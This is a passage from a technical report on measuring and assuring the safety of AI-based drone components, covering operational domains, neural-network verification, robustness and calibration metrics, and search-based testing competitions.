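Testers can save most of that time by covering every pair of levels instead of every full combination. Six parameters with five levels each form 15 pairs of parameters, and each pair has 25 combinations of levels, which makes 375 in all. Each test condition sets all six parameters, so it covers 15 of these combinations. Covering all 375 therefore takes at least 25 test conditions, and an arrangement exists that does it in 25. The same reasoning applies to groups of three or more parameters.

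| What the tests cover | Test conditions | Flight time, at ten 10-minute flights each |
|---|---|---|
| Every level of every parameter | 5 | 8 hours |
| Every pair of levels | 25 | 42 hours |
| Every group of three levels | 125 | 208 hours |
| Every combination | 15,625 | 26,042 hours |

The smaller plans can miss failures that occur only when several conditions combine. A camera may cope with low sun on dry paving, with wet paving at noon, and with low sun on wet paving when the sun is behind it. But when the drone flies towards a low sun over wet paving, the glare could hide a person. The 25-condition plan covers 500 of the 2,500 possible groups of three levels, so it has a one in five chance of including any particular group.

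Even the full plan can miss problems that occur between the tested levels. For example, a drone might resonate in wind of 7 metres per second but fly steadily at the tested levels of 5 and 10. The hours in the table also leave out the wait for suitable weather, which could be long for heavy rain at dusk in a strong wind. Testers can drop combinations that never occur, such as snow on a hot day, and spend more of their flights on combinations that engineers or automated searches identify as dangerous.

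### Conditions that nobody listed or counted

All these calculations assume that the list of parameters is complete. A team that never thought of garden trampolines or the drone's own shadow will not vary them on purpose, however many flights it makes. Learned components make this worse because developers often do not know which image features the network relies on.

The frequencies may be unknown too. In the earlier example, if rain at dusk occurs on 2% of flights instead of 0.5%, the overall miss rate rises from 0.2% to 0.5% with the same detector. The MLEAP team names the lack of reliable information about real distributions as one of the main difficulties in assessing data.

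Field recordings can reveal forgotten parameters and show how often conditions occur, but they can miss rare conditions. A condition that arises once in 1,000 flights has about a 61% chance of never appearing in 500 flights. Summer flights over one town also reveal little about winter conditions in another.

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, also from DLR, goes further and builds the domain itself out of recorded data. Every recorded state contributes a similarity score between 0 and 1, which falls as a new state gets further away from it. The method combines the scores as

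α = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − α_N)

so that a state with a similarity of 0.5 to each of two recorded states scores 0.75. A state counts as inside the domain if α reaches a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that it should reject at most 10% of states like those already recorded.

They tested this on collision-avoidance data whose true domain they already knew. More than 99% of the states the method accepted were inside that domain. However, it accepted only 59% of the permitted test states for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one, because the recordings missed large parts of the domain. Even the 622,110 recorded states for the vertical system left wide gaps. The method would probably reject fewer states in normal operation, because the test states were deliberately spread out.

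The DLR framework for writing the domain as a table is more cautious about recordings. It uses existing datasets to find missing parameters but not to generate the domain, since the datasets may not represent real operation. According to the framework, EASA's guidance is unclear on whether a domain derived from data is acceptable. The data-based method has a further weakness, which its own paper acknowledges. A dangerous condition that appears in the recordings counts as inside the domain unless someone labels it as excluded, so experts are still necessary even with plenty of data.

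The same score can serve as a runtime monitor. As the drone moves away from familiar conditions, α falls, and the system can warn the pilot or switch to a safer mode before α crosses the limit. The score handles gaps in the data much better than a boundary drawn around all the recorded points. When the researchers excluded one region of the vertical system's domain, such a boundary wrongly accepted 55% of the test points there. Their method accepted 4%, or about 0.5% once they gave it examples from the excluded region. But the score compares only the listed parameters, so it would be the same for a garden with a trampoline as for one without. A monitor that examined the image might detect the trampoline, but if it used a neural network, it would need its own training data, assurance and operational design domain.

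An operator can also narrow the permitted domain to conditions that testers have covered well. Cutting each of the six parameters from five levels to three leaves 729 combinations and shortens the full test plan from 26,000 hours to 1,215. Developers can still train the component on a wider range of conditions than the drone is allowed to fly in, which can make it more stable near the limits.

Restricting the conditions in which a drone may fly makes it less useful, and a restriction works only if someone can detect when it applies. An operator can check for snow before take-off, but rain may start when the drone is halfway to its destination. The drone then needs a safe way to return or land in conditions that its normal domain excludes, and testers have to cover that return or landing as well.

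## How is robustness measured?

Engineers call a learned component robust if it keeps giving the same answer when its input changes slightly, or if it keeps working when fog or a faulty sensor degrades the input. They also call a whole drone robust if it stays safe when something disturbs the flight. A drone can have one of these three properties without the others, so each needs its own metric.

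| Property | Metric | Example for a drone looking for a landing site |
|---|---|---|
| Stable output | Largest change in the input that provably leaves the answer the same | Making any pixels one step brighter or darker never turns "occupied" into "clear" |
| Retained performance | Performance in degraded conditions, compared with clear ones | The detector finds 98% of occupied sites in light fog and 99% in clear air |
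| Safe flight | Share of disturbed flights that stay within safe limits | In gusts of up to 10 metres per second, the drone stays 5 metres from people on 999 flights in 1,000 |

### Small changes to the input

A network is locally robust at an input x if it gives the same answer for every input within a distance ε of x. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) measure distance in *Reluplex* by the largest change to any single input value. For a grey image with whole-number brightness values from 0 to 255, ε = 1 lets each pixel stay the same or become one step brighter or darker. An image of 100 by 100 pixels then has up to 3 to the power of 10,000 variants, far too many to test one by one.

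A solver instead uses algebra to look for a counterexample. Engineers give it the network's equations, the permitted range of each input, and the condition that some other answer scores highest. If the solver shows that no input meets all these conditions, it has proved local robustness. If it finds an input that does, engineers can run that input through the network to confirm the error.

The network's hidden nodes make the problem hard. Many networks use a node called a ReLU, which passes on a positive value unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Once the solver fixes which case applies to each node, the remaining equations are linear and easy to solve. But 300 such nodes have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases. Katz and colleagues show that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance quickly.

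A toy network shows how solvers avoid most of this work. Its only input is the brightness x of a landing site, from 0 to 1, and it has two hidden nodes:

h₁ = max(0, x − 0.4)

h₂ = max(0, 0.7 − x)

margin = 1 − 2h₁ − h₂

The network outputs "occupied" if the margin is positive. At x = 0.5 the margin is 0.6. To prove local robustness there for ε = 0.3, the solver must show that the margin stays positive for every x from 0.2 to 0.8. It first calculates the largest value each hidden node can take, which gives a lower limit on the margin. If that limit is negative, the solver splits the range at the points where a node switches on or off and repeats the calculation on each part.

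| Range of x | Largest h₁ | Largest h₂ | Lower limit on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.8, unsplit | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |

The first limit is too pessimistic because no single x makes both nodes large. After the split, all three limits are positive, which completes the proof. For ε = 0.5, the solver would find a counterexample, such as x = 0.95, where the margin is −0.1 and the answer changes to "clear". Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best current tools combine limits and splitting in this way.

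A proof covers every input in the range, including those that no tester would think of. It doesn't show that the network's output is correct, since a network that classified every input as "clear" would be locally robust everywhere. It also applies only around the chosen input. Katz and colleagues define a global version that covers all inputs, but they could prove it only for small networks.

### The ACAS Xu networks

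Much of this research has used ACAS Xu, a system that advises a drone how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified hardware. An experimental version replaced the table with 45 small networks that need less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five options: no turn needed, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

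Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks because an error could lie between the simulated points. They wrote ten requirements and checked them with their solver, Reluplex. For example, they proved that 42 networks never output "no turn needed" in specified situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead.

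One counterexample showed that a requirement was too strict. The requirement was that "no turn needed" should never be the worst-scored option when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 networks, but the researchers later accepted the behaviour because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. Another counterexample revealed a fault in a network. When the two aircraft were far apart vertically and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the network should have repeated that advice or advised that the aircraft were clear of conflict, but for one input it did neither. Simulations had shown the same discrepancy, and the researchers wrote that retraining would address it.

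They also tested local robustness at five arbitrary inputs to one network. At three of them, the advice stayed the same for every ε up to 0.1. At the other two, the solver found a counterexample for ε = 0.05 but proved that none existed for ε = 0.025. Larger values of ε took much longer to check. At one input, the proof took 6 seconds for ε = 0.01 and about four hours for ε = 0.1.

These values mean little until they are converted into physical units. If each input is scaled so that its full range has length 1, ε = 0.05 is 3,000 feet for a distance of up to 60,000 feet and 18 degrees for an angle of up to 360 degrees. A sensor might measure distance to within 50 feet but get the angle wrong by 20 degrees. A useful property would therefore set a separate limit for each input, based on the known errors of its sensor.

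Cofer (2023) described a similar check on a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. The solver proved that the aircraft always turns away from another flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. It also found that the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance, which the engineers had not intended.

### What verification tools can handle now

Checks that once took hours now take at most a couple of minutes. Applying the ten ACAS Xu requirements to the relevant networks gives 186 cases. In the 2025 competition, three tools solved all of them, including five that Reluplex had failed to finish, with a limit of 116 seconds per case. They proved that the requirement held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. At least 35 of those counterexamples concern the requirement that turned out to be too strict.

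Networks that process images are harder to verify. The table shows how many cases the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved in 2025, by proof or counterexample.

| Network | Input values | Cases solved |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Classifier for indoor objects (MetaRoom) | 5,376 | 99 of 100 |
| Simplified object detector (YOLO) | 8,112 | 61 of 72 |
| Classifier for 200 kinds of object (TinyImageNet) | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
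| Classifier for 100 kinds of object (CIFAR-100) | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| Large classifier (VGG16) | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

Some of the figures are low partly because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the CIFAR-100 and transformer tests, left out images that were easy to verify. Network size alone does not determine the result. The large classifier has 138 million parameters, but some of its cases change only a single pixel. The transformers are deliberately shallow and narrow so that verification tools can handle them, and they label only about 60% of unaltered images correctly.

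For drones, the main limitation is that the verified changes are so small. The transformer cases alter each pixel by one brightness step in 255. The MetaRoom cases move the camera by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, which a drone flying at 10 metres per second covers in a microsecond. A proof at that scale rules out some erratic behaviour, but it doesn't cover vibration or fog.

The tools also make mistakes. SoundnessBench, a set of 50 cases, contains only false properties whose counterexamples are hard to find. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all 50, but NeuralSAT wrongly reported proofs for 12 and CORA for 18. Rounding creates further disputes, because some counterexamples break a property on one computer but not on another. On CIFAR-100, NNV came first with 190 reported proofs when the organisers required counterexamples to break the property exactly. When they allowed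 a tolerance of one millionth, they counted 19 of those proofs as wrong and NNV's score fell to zero. An authority that accepts a proof as evidence therefore needs to know which tool produced it and how that tool handles rounding. Kaulen and colleagues suggest that competitions should eventually require proofs that others can check.

The next competition took place in Lisbon in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes its goal as an objective comparison of the tools' scalability and speed. A faster or more scalable tool does not make the property it checks more relevant to flight.

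Engineers can verify robustness to larger and more realistic changes by describing those changes with a few numbers. In one 2025 benchmark, a generator network turns four numbers into a camera image for a taxiing aircraft. Two give the aircraft's position and heading, and two represent changes in the surroundings. The verification tools treat the generator and the steering network as a single network, so they search four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. Six of the seven tools solved all 60 cases. Engineers could represent fog in the same way, with one input for its density, but the proof would cover only images that the generator can produce.

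### Fog, glare and faulty sensors

Engineers usually measure the effect of bad weather with corruption tests. They take labelled images from clear conditions, add artificial fog, blur, glare or noise at several strengths, and run the detector on both versions. A person on the landing site is still there after the fog is added, so the labels remain valid. Nothing else has changed, so any difference in the score comes from the corruption.

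Adel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) note in *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* that universally agreed metrics exist for many aspects of accuracy and performance. A common summary of corruption tests is the performance retained, which is the score on corrupted images divided by the score on clean ones. But this ratio can favour the wrong detector, as an invented comparison shows.

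| Detector | Occupied sites found in clear air | Found in fog | Performance retained | Missed in fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 90% | 91% | 10% |
| B | 80% | 76% | 95% | 24% |

Detector B retains more of its performance because it started lower, yet it misses more than twice as many occupied sites in fog as detector A. The ratio also understates detector A's decline. Detector A retains 91% of its performance, but its miss rate rises tenfold, from 1% to 10%. The threshold should therefore apply to the miss rate, with the ratio as additional information.

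Testers also need to express the strength of a corruption in physical units. "Fog level 3" in an image-editing program doesn't correspond to anything in an operational design domain, but visibility in metres does. If visibility V is the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, the share of contrast that remains at a distance d is about

exp(−3d / V)

A camera 40 metres above a site keeps about 55% of the contrast when visibility is 200 metres, but only about 9% when visibility is 50 metres. A tester can use this formula to produce images at the exact visibility limit specified in the operating conditions.

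A pass shows that the miss rate on the test images stays within the limit under the chosen corruption at the chosen strengths. A test with uniform artificial fog omits the droplets that real fog leaves on the lens, the dimmer light and the variation in fog from place to place.

Some sensor faults don't make the image look worse. If the camera freezes, the detector keeps receiving a sharp picture of an empty garden and may label it "clear" while a child walks onto the site. That label is correct for the image, so a test of image accuracy would miss the fault. The property to test therefore has to concern time, for example that the drone rejects any image more than half a second old. Testers can check this by freezing, delaying or dropping the data during a flight and measuring how long the drone takes to respond.

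### Confidence and unfamiliar images

Bad weather is less dangerous if the detector's confidence falls along with its accuracy. A detector is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. To measure this, testers group the answers by confidence and compare the average confidence in each group with the share that was correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group. Suppose a detector declares 1,000 sites clear in fog:

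| Answers | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 98% | 95% | 3 points |
| 200 | 70% | 80% | 10 points |

The expected calibration error is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.4 percentage points. The second group has the larger gap, but a drone that lands only when its confidence is above 95% ignores those answers. The danger comes from the first group, which contains 40 wrong answers when the stated confidence implies 16. A more useful property would limit the error rate among the answers on which the drone acts.

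A detector can be well calibrated without being useful. If one site in five is occupied, a detector that reports "clear, 80% confidence" for every site is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish occupied sites from clear ones. Calibration also depends on the test data, so a detector whose confidence is accurate on sunny days may be badly overconfident at dusk.

A network can also be confident about something that was absent from its training data, such as snow or a garden trampoline. Developers can add a score for how unfamiliar each image is and reject images above a limit. They can then measure the share of unfamiliar images that the system rejects and the share of familiar images that it rejects by mistake. Many studies combine these rates into one number, the AUROC, which is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a random familiar one. A perfect AUROC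 is 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

A method that does well on such a test can still raise too many false alarms in flight. If it rejects 5% of familiar images and the camera takes ten images per second, it will raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. False alarms may also outnumber correct ones. If 100 of 10,000 images are unfamiliar, a method that catches 90% of them and rejects 5% of the rest raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones. Requiring several alarms in a row reduces the false ones but delays the response.

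The result also depends on which images testers choose as unfamiliar. Photographs of kitchens are easy to distinguish from aerial images, while a lawn with a thin layer of snow is much harder. An unfamiliar image does not always cause an error, so testers should also count how many of the detector's actual misses the method catches. A pass shows only that the method recognises the kinds of novelty included in the test.

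### Why good components can make an unsafe drone

A drone rarely crashes because its detector is wrong about one frame. Suppose the drone can recover from four missed frames in a row but not five, and the detector misses 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing five particular frames in a row is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. But fog lasts much longer than five frames, so misses tend to cluster. In the table, a tenth of all frames are foggy and the overall miss rate is still 10%.

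| Miss rate in fog | Miss rate elsewhere | Chance of missing five frames in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50% | 5.6% | 1 in 320 |
| 90% | 1.1% | 1 in 17 |
| 100% | 0% | 1 in 10 |

All four detectors would get the same score in an ordinary image test. To tell them apart, testers need recordings of continuous flights, from which they can count runs of consecutive misses.

Extra sensors may help less than expected for the same reason. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) examines a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft to the centre of the runway after touchdown, using cameras on the nose and both wings. If three cameras each failed independently in 10% of frames, all three would fail together in one frame in 1,000. If fog caused all the failures by blinding all the cameras at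 once, they would fail together in one frame in ten.

Paul and colleagues conclude that analysing AI models in isolation is not enough for safety-critical aircraft. They propose a structured argument that connects evidence about the network, such as its accuracy and robustness, to the hazards of the whole aircraft. Such an argument can show where evidence is missing, for instance if nobody has measured how often all the cameras fail together, but measuring that rate still requires tests. The FAA published the work in July 2026, though it does not represent FAA policy.

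The FAA had published a broader assessment of verification methods in June. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) finds that AI in safety-critical aircraft systems still needs significant advances in assurance frameworks and certification processes. It considers runtime monitors and calls for better ways to manage the uncertainty of AI models and more research on real-time monitoring and how people interact with AI. The project behind the report ended in September 2024, before the 2025 verification results, but those results mostly concern networks on their own, so they do little to weaken the report's conclusion about whole systems.

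Errors can also build up through the drone's movement. Suppose a component estimates sideways speed from camera images and is always wrong by 0.1 metres per second in the same direction. Each estimate might pass a test that allows errors of up to 0.2 metres per second, but after a minute the drone will have drifted 6 metres if nothing else corrects it. Random errors of the same size would largely cancel out. The drift also changes what the camera records next, so the drone may record images unlike those in the test set.

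Robustness tests of the whole drone measure how disturbances affect its flight. Testers introduce a gust, a weak motor, a lost satellite signal or a run of missed frames, and record the closest approach to an obstacle, the largest deviation from the route and the time to recover. For a collision-avoidance system, they can compare the risk of collision with and without it. A pass shows that the drone stayed within its limits under the disturbances tested, at the strengths and times chosen. It may not show why. Another part of the system may have compensated for a weak component, and a software update could remove that compensation.

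Solvers can also verify some complete control loops. Sasaki (2026) contrasts the competition for networks on their own with a separate one for networks that control a moving system, where the tools must track how each command changes the next state.

The 2025 competition for networks also included a control problem for a simplified two-dimensional quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. The aim was to prove that the controller brings the drone back to a steady state from anywhere in a given region. The proof uses a function V of the drone's position and motion that is lowest at the steady state, like height in a bowl. If V falls at every step, the drone must move towards that state. α,β-CROWN solved all 80 cases, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. However, a small network with six inputs represented the drone's physics, so the proofs do not cover anything that this model omits, such as a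 delayed camera image or a damaged rotor.

### Drones that follow instructions in words

Some experimental drones use language models to carry out instructions such as "fly past the collapsed bridge and find people waving from the rooftops", an example from Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs*. Benchmarks for these drones mainly use two metrics. The success rate is the share of missions in which the drone stops within a set distance of the goal. Success weighted by path length (SPL) also takes account of how direct the route was:

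SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

N is the number of missions. For each mission, S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, ℓ is the length of the shortest route, and p is the distance the drone flew. SPL and success rate can rank two drones in opposite orders. A drone that completes six of ten missions but flies twice the shortest distance each time has a success rate of 60% and an SPL of 0.3, while one that completes four by the shortest route has a success rate of 40% and an SPL of 0.4.

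Neither metric measures safety directly. A drone that passes two metres above a playground on its way to the goal can get the maximum score on both, and a detour around the playground would lower its SPL. An operator would also need to record the number of collisions, the smallest distance to people and any entry into forbidden airspace.

Chen and colleagues identify ambiguous instructions as a primary challenge, but the standard metrics don't show how much a mission's success depends on the wording of its instructions. Testers could give the drone each mission in five equivalent wordings and measure the share of missions that succeed with all five. If the success rate is 70% for each wording, that share could be anywhere from zero to 70%, and would be about 17% if the failures were independent.

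Formal verification has covered only small parts of such systems. In a 2025 benchmark called safeNLP, a separate model converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters assigns the result to one of two classes. The solver α,β-CROWN checks whether every point in a box containing several rewordings of a sentence gets the same class. It solved all 1,080 cases, finding counterexamples in 647 of them. Many points in a box may not match any real sentence, so a counterexample is not necessarily an instruction that someone could give. safeNLP suggests using verified networks of this kind as filters for larger systems. A drone could use one to screen instructions, but the language model that plans the flight would remain unverified.

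Long missions also give errors more chances to accumulate. If a mission requires 20 correct decisions and the drone gets each one right 98% of the time, it completes only 67% of missions without an error, assuming errors are independent. Many errors are harmless if the drone can correct them. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) therefore asks for evidence that local errors do not grow into failures of the whole system. It also surveys metrics for qualities that a success rate can hide, such as whether the system follows its rules and whether it drifts from its original goal. Testers could gather such evidence for a drone by withholding a map or delaying a position update halfway through a mission, then recording whether the drone recovers, lands safely or continues on a wrong assumption.

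## How are dangerous edge cases found?

Some failures need such a specific combination of conditions that neither random tests nor an evenly spaced plan is likely to include it. A drone may avoid either of two walls but clip one of them when the gap between them has a certain width and angle. Search-based testing looks for these edge cases by using the result of each test to choose the next:

1. Engineers describe a scenario with a few numbers, such as the position, size and rotation of each obstacle.
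2. A simulator flies the drone through the scenario.
3. A program scores how close the flight came to an accident, for example by the smallest distance between the drone and an obstacle.
4. An algorithm changes the numbers to propose a scenario that is likely to be worse, and the loop starts again.

The score has to be graded, because a pass or fail result would give the algorithm no direction until the first crash. If moving a wall half a metre to the left cuts the clearance from 4 metres to 3, the algorithm can try moving the wall further left. Evolutionary algorithms, a common choice for step 4, keep the scenarios with the smallest clearance and alter or combine them to make new ones.

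Two box-shaped obstacles take ten numbers to describe, which gives far too many layouts to fly them all, even in a simulator.

### The UAV testing competition

Researchers have compared these algorithms since 2024 in the UAV testing competition. Entrants submit programs that place obstacles in a simulated drone's way. The ICST conference and the SBFT workshop, both for software testing research, now run the competition jointly.

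The software under test is PX4-Avoidance, an open-source module for the PX4 autopilot that detects obstacles with a camera and reroutes the drone around them. Its route planner is a conventional algorithm rather than a neural network, but the search uses only the outcome of each flight, so the same method works on learned components.

The obstacles are boxes that stand on the ground inside an area of 70 by 40 metres. They must be taller than the drone's flight height, must not overlap, and must leave a route the drone could fly. The rules allowed four boxes in 2024 and three in 2025. A test counts as critical if the drone comes within 1.5 metres of a box, a limit the organisers took from earlier research.

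Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues (2024), in *SBFT Tool Competition 2024*, set out how the organisers score severity. A simulated run earns 5 points if the drone comes within 0.25 metres of an obstacle, 2 points if it comes within 1 metre, 1 point if it comes within 1.5 metres, and none otherwise. The organisers run each test several times, average the points and calculate:

test score = 10 × average points / (number of obstacles² × average flight time in minutes)

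A two-obstacle test that causes a crash in every run and has an average flight time of three minutes scores 10 × 5 / (4 × 3) ≈ 4.2. With three obstacles, the same result scores 1.9. The formula therefore gives higher scores to short, simple tests, which are also easier to rebuild outdoors.

Without a reward for diversity, a program could find one dangerous layout and submit it repeatedly with tiny changes. In 2024, the organisers cut a program's score if its tests led to nearly identical flight paths. In 2025, they instead measured how much the obstacles in different tests overlapped on the ground. They ranked the programs on failures and diversity, giving failures three times the weight. In 2026, failures counted for half, and variety in the obstacles and variety in the flight paths counted for a quarter each.

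### Results in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 round received five entries, according to Khatiri, Zohdinasab and colleagues (2025). The organisers added an older program, Surrealist, as a baseline. Each program could run 100 simulations per mission, and the organisers scored up to 20 of its tests. The table adds up the results for three missions from *Model-Based UAV Test Case Generation* (Shrinah and Bennett, 2025).

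| Program | Critical tests | Failure score | Diversity score (maximum 3) | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-Random | 24 | 17.26 | 2.57 | 1 |
| Evolv-1 | 20 | 13.04 | 2.57 | 2 |
| TGen-UQ | 2 | 1.95 | 2.84 | 3 |
| PALM | 40 | 4.52 | 1.47 | Joint 4 |
| Surrealist | 15 | 6.21 | 0.60 | Joint 4 |
| OptObstacles | 1 | 0.44 | 2.75 | 6 |

The ranking depends heavily on the scoring rules. PALM produced the most critical tests but finished joint fourth, because those tests earned few points each and resembled one another. TGen-UQ, which uses a form of reinforcement learning to place obstacles, came third with only two critical tests. It received full credit for diversity because it submitted five or six tests per mission with obstacles that hardly overlapped, even though most of the tests were harmless. A developer looking for faults to fix would probably have learned more from PALM or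 from Evolv-1, an evolutionary program.

The organisers' dataset for the third round, *UAV Testing Competition 2026* (2026), covers four missions, and the two venues ranked their entrants separately. In *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026) rescored the entries on three of these missions and added a new program of their own, so their ranking is not the official one. The scores below are again totals for three missions.

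| Program | Critical tests | Failure score | Obstacle variety | Flight-path variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent-UAV-Gen | 43 of 56 | 47.7 | 26.3 | 10.3 |
| Shrinah and colleagues' program | 58 of 60 | 31.9 | 88.7 | 6.5 |
| TLQD | 21 of 60 | 16.9 | 31.3 | 77.4 |
| Surrealist | 21 of 53 | 20.7 | 8.5 | 7.9 |

Intelligent-UAV-Gen came first in this ranking, and would have even without the added program. Varied obstacles do not guarantee varied flights. Shrinah and colleagues' program had the most varied obstacles but the least varied flight paths, possibly because it used small boxes, which rarely overlap but may push the drone only slightly off its route. TLQD's flights varied far more, but only about a third of its tests were critical.

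### Screening scenarios before the full simulation

The program that won in 2025 generates layouts at random, within rules based on how the route planner behaves. In *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator*, Shrinah and Eder (2025) observed that two walls are enough to force the drone into an S-shaped path close to both. One wall blocks the route, and the other stands at a right angle to it, close enough to prevent a wide turn.

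A simplified simulator then estimates the drone's path through each layout. It runs the same planner as the full simulator but replaces the physics with rough assumptions, such as a top speed of 3 metres per second. Only layouts with an estimated clearance below 1.5 metres go on to the full simulator. Shrinah and Bennett estimate that 1,000 layouts take about 100 hours in the full simulator and 1.5 hours in the simplified one. A neural network that imitates the simplified simulator needs about 65 seconds.

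Screening can miss dangerous layouts, because nobody flies the ones that the simplified simulator rates as safe. The simulator leaves out the drone's flight dynamics, so it could rate a layout as safe even though the drone's momentum would carry it into a wall.

Shrinah and colleagues' 2026 program screens layouts with a surrogate model, a neural network that predicts the clearance directly from the obstacles' ten numbers. They trained it on 2,716 full simulations of a single straight flight. To use it for another mission, the program picks one straight segment of the route, then shifts and rotates the segment and its surrounding obstacles together until the segment lines up with the training flight. This assumes that a wall 3 metres to the left of the route has much the same effect whether the drone is flying north or east.

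With the surrogate, 375 of 900 simulations (42%) were critical. On the training flight, about 10% of randomly generated simulations were critical. At that rate, random generation would have needed about 3,800 simulations to find 375 critical tests. The surrogate needed about 3,600, including 2,716 for training, so it saved little on these missions. The saving grows with each new mission because the network does not need retraining.

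The symmetry is only approximate. The surrogate's typical error was 0.5 metres on layouts like those in its training data, but 0.7 to 1.5 metres on the competition missions, which is large relative to the 1.5-metre limit. The errors were greatest on missions whose routes cross the obstacle area two or three times, because the training flight crosses it only once. The program would have won the 2024 and 2025 rounds under their rules, but its developers already knew the missions, the scoring formulas and their rivals' results.

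### Starting from a real flight

A search that can put walls anywhere may find failures that no operator would encounter. Surrealist reduces this problem by starting from the log of a real flight. It adjusts the obstacles in a simulator until the simulated flight reproduces the recorded one, then moves and resizes them step by step to make the flight more dangerous. The resulting scenario stays close to the real flight, but this does not show that the drone would fail in the same way outdoors. Staying close to one flight also limits variety, which helps explain Surrealist's low diversity score in 2025.

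Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*, adapted Surrealist for a four-legged inspection robot. They used only its second stage and designed the starting scenarios by hand. An experimental navigation algorithm completed 40.3% of the resulting missions, while a newer one completed 71.2% of them. The comparison favours the newer algorithm because the researchers had searched for scenarios that would defeat the older one. They also generated a separate set of tests against the newer algorithm, which is a fairer way to look for its weaknesses.

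### The most probable path to failure

Adaptive stress testing searches for failures that are both likely and severe. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu.

The simulator advances in short steps, and at each step the algorithm chooses a disturbance, such as a gust or a sensor error. Its score for that step is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so unlikely disturbances lower the total more. If the flight ends in a failure, the algorithm gets a large bonus. If not, it gets a penalty that grows with how far the drone was from an accident. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the failure with the highest total is the most probable one the algorithm has found.

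Suppose the sideways gust in each second follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 2 metres per second, independently of the other seconds. The drone hits a wall if the gusts over five seconds add up to 10 metres per second. One gust of 10 metres per second with four calm seconds would cause a crash, as would five gusts of 2 metres per second, but the five moderate gusts are about 22,000 times as likely. A search that scored only the drone's clearance would rank the two sequences equally, whereas adaptive stress testing, which also scores likelihood, would rank the moderate gusts higher.

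The method needs a probability for every disturbance. Weather records can supply the probability of a gust, but the competition gives no figure for how often a drone meets two tall walls at right angles. The search also returns individual paths to failure rather than the total probability of failing, and it can miss the most probable path if it stops too early.

### Does erratic steering predict danger?

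Search-based testing also produces many dangerous flights for researchers to study. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues, 2025) used Surrealist to generate about 5,000 simulated flights of PX4-Avoidance to investigate whether the drone's steering becomes erratic before it gets too close to an obstacle. "Uncertainty" here means inconsistent steering commands, such as repeated turns left and right, rather than a neural network's reported confidence.

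Three of the researchers independently labelled 731 flights as safe or unsafe and as certain or uncertain, with each final label decided by majority vote. They called a flight unsafe if the drone came within 1 metre of an obstacle, or within 3 metres on a path with a high risk of collision. Their labels differed from the 1.5-metre rule in 9% of flights in one set and 12% in the other, mainly because they judged some passes closer than 1.5 metres to be safe. The competition's critical tests may therefore include flights that an expert would consider safe.

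The researchers also built Superialist, a runtime monitor that uses only the heading commands sent to the drone. Its neural network learns to reproduce five-second stretches of normal flight. It reproduces unfamiliar patterns poorly, so a large error over several stretches triggers an alarm.

| Result | Flights from a modified search | Flights from the original Surrealist |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain flights that were unsafe | 16 of 32 (50%) | 123 of 166 (74%) |
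| Certain flights that were unsafe | 9 of 157 (6%) | 15 of 376 (4%) |
| Unsafe flights with an alarm | 13 of 25 (52%) | 120 of 138 (87%) |
| Safe flights with an alarm | 17 of 164 (10%) | 42 of 404 (10%) |

Uncertain flights were roughly 9 to 19 times as likely to be unsafe as certain ones. On average, the first alarm came 42 to 50 seconds before the drone got within 1 metre of an obstacle, which would often leave time for a pilot or backup system to act. But the monitor missed 12 of the 25 unsafe flights in the more varied set. Detecting erratic steering better would not fully solve this, because the drone flew steadily into danger in nine of those 25 flights.

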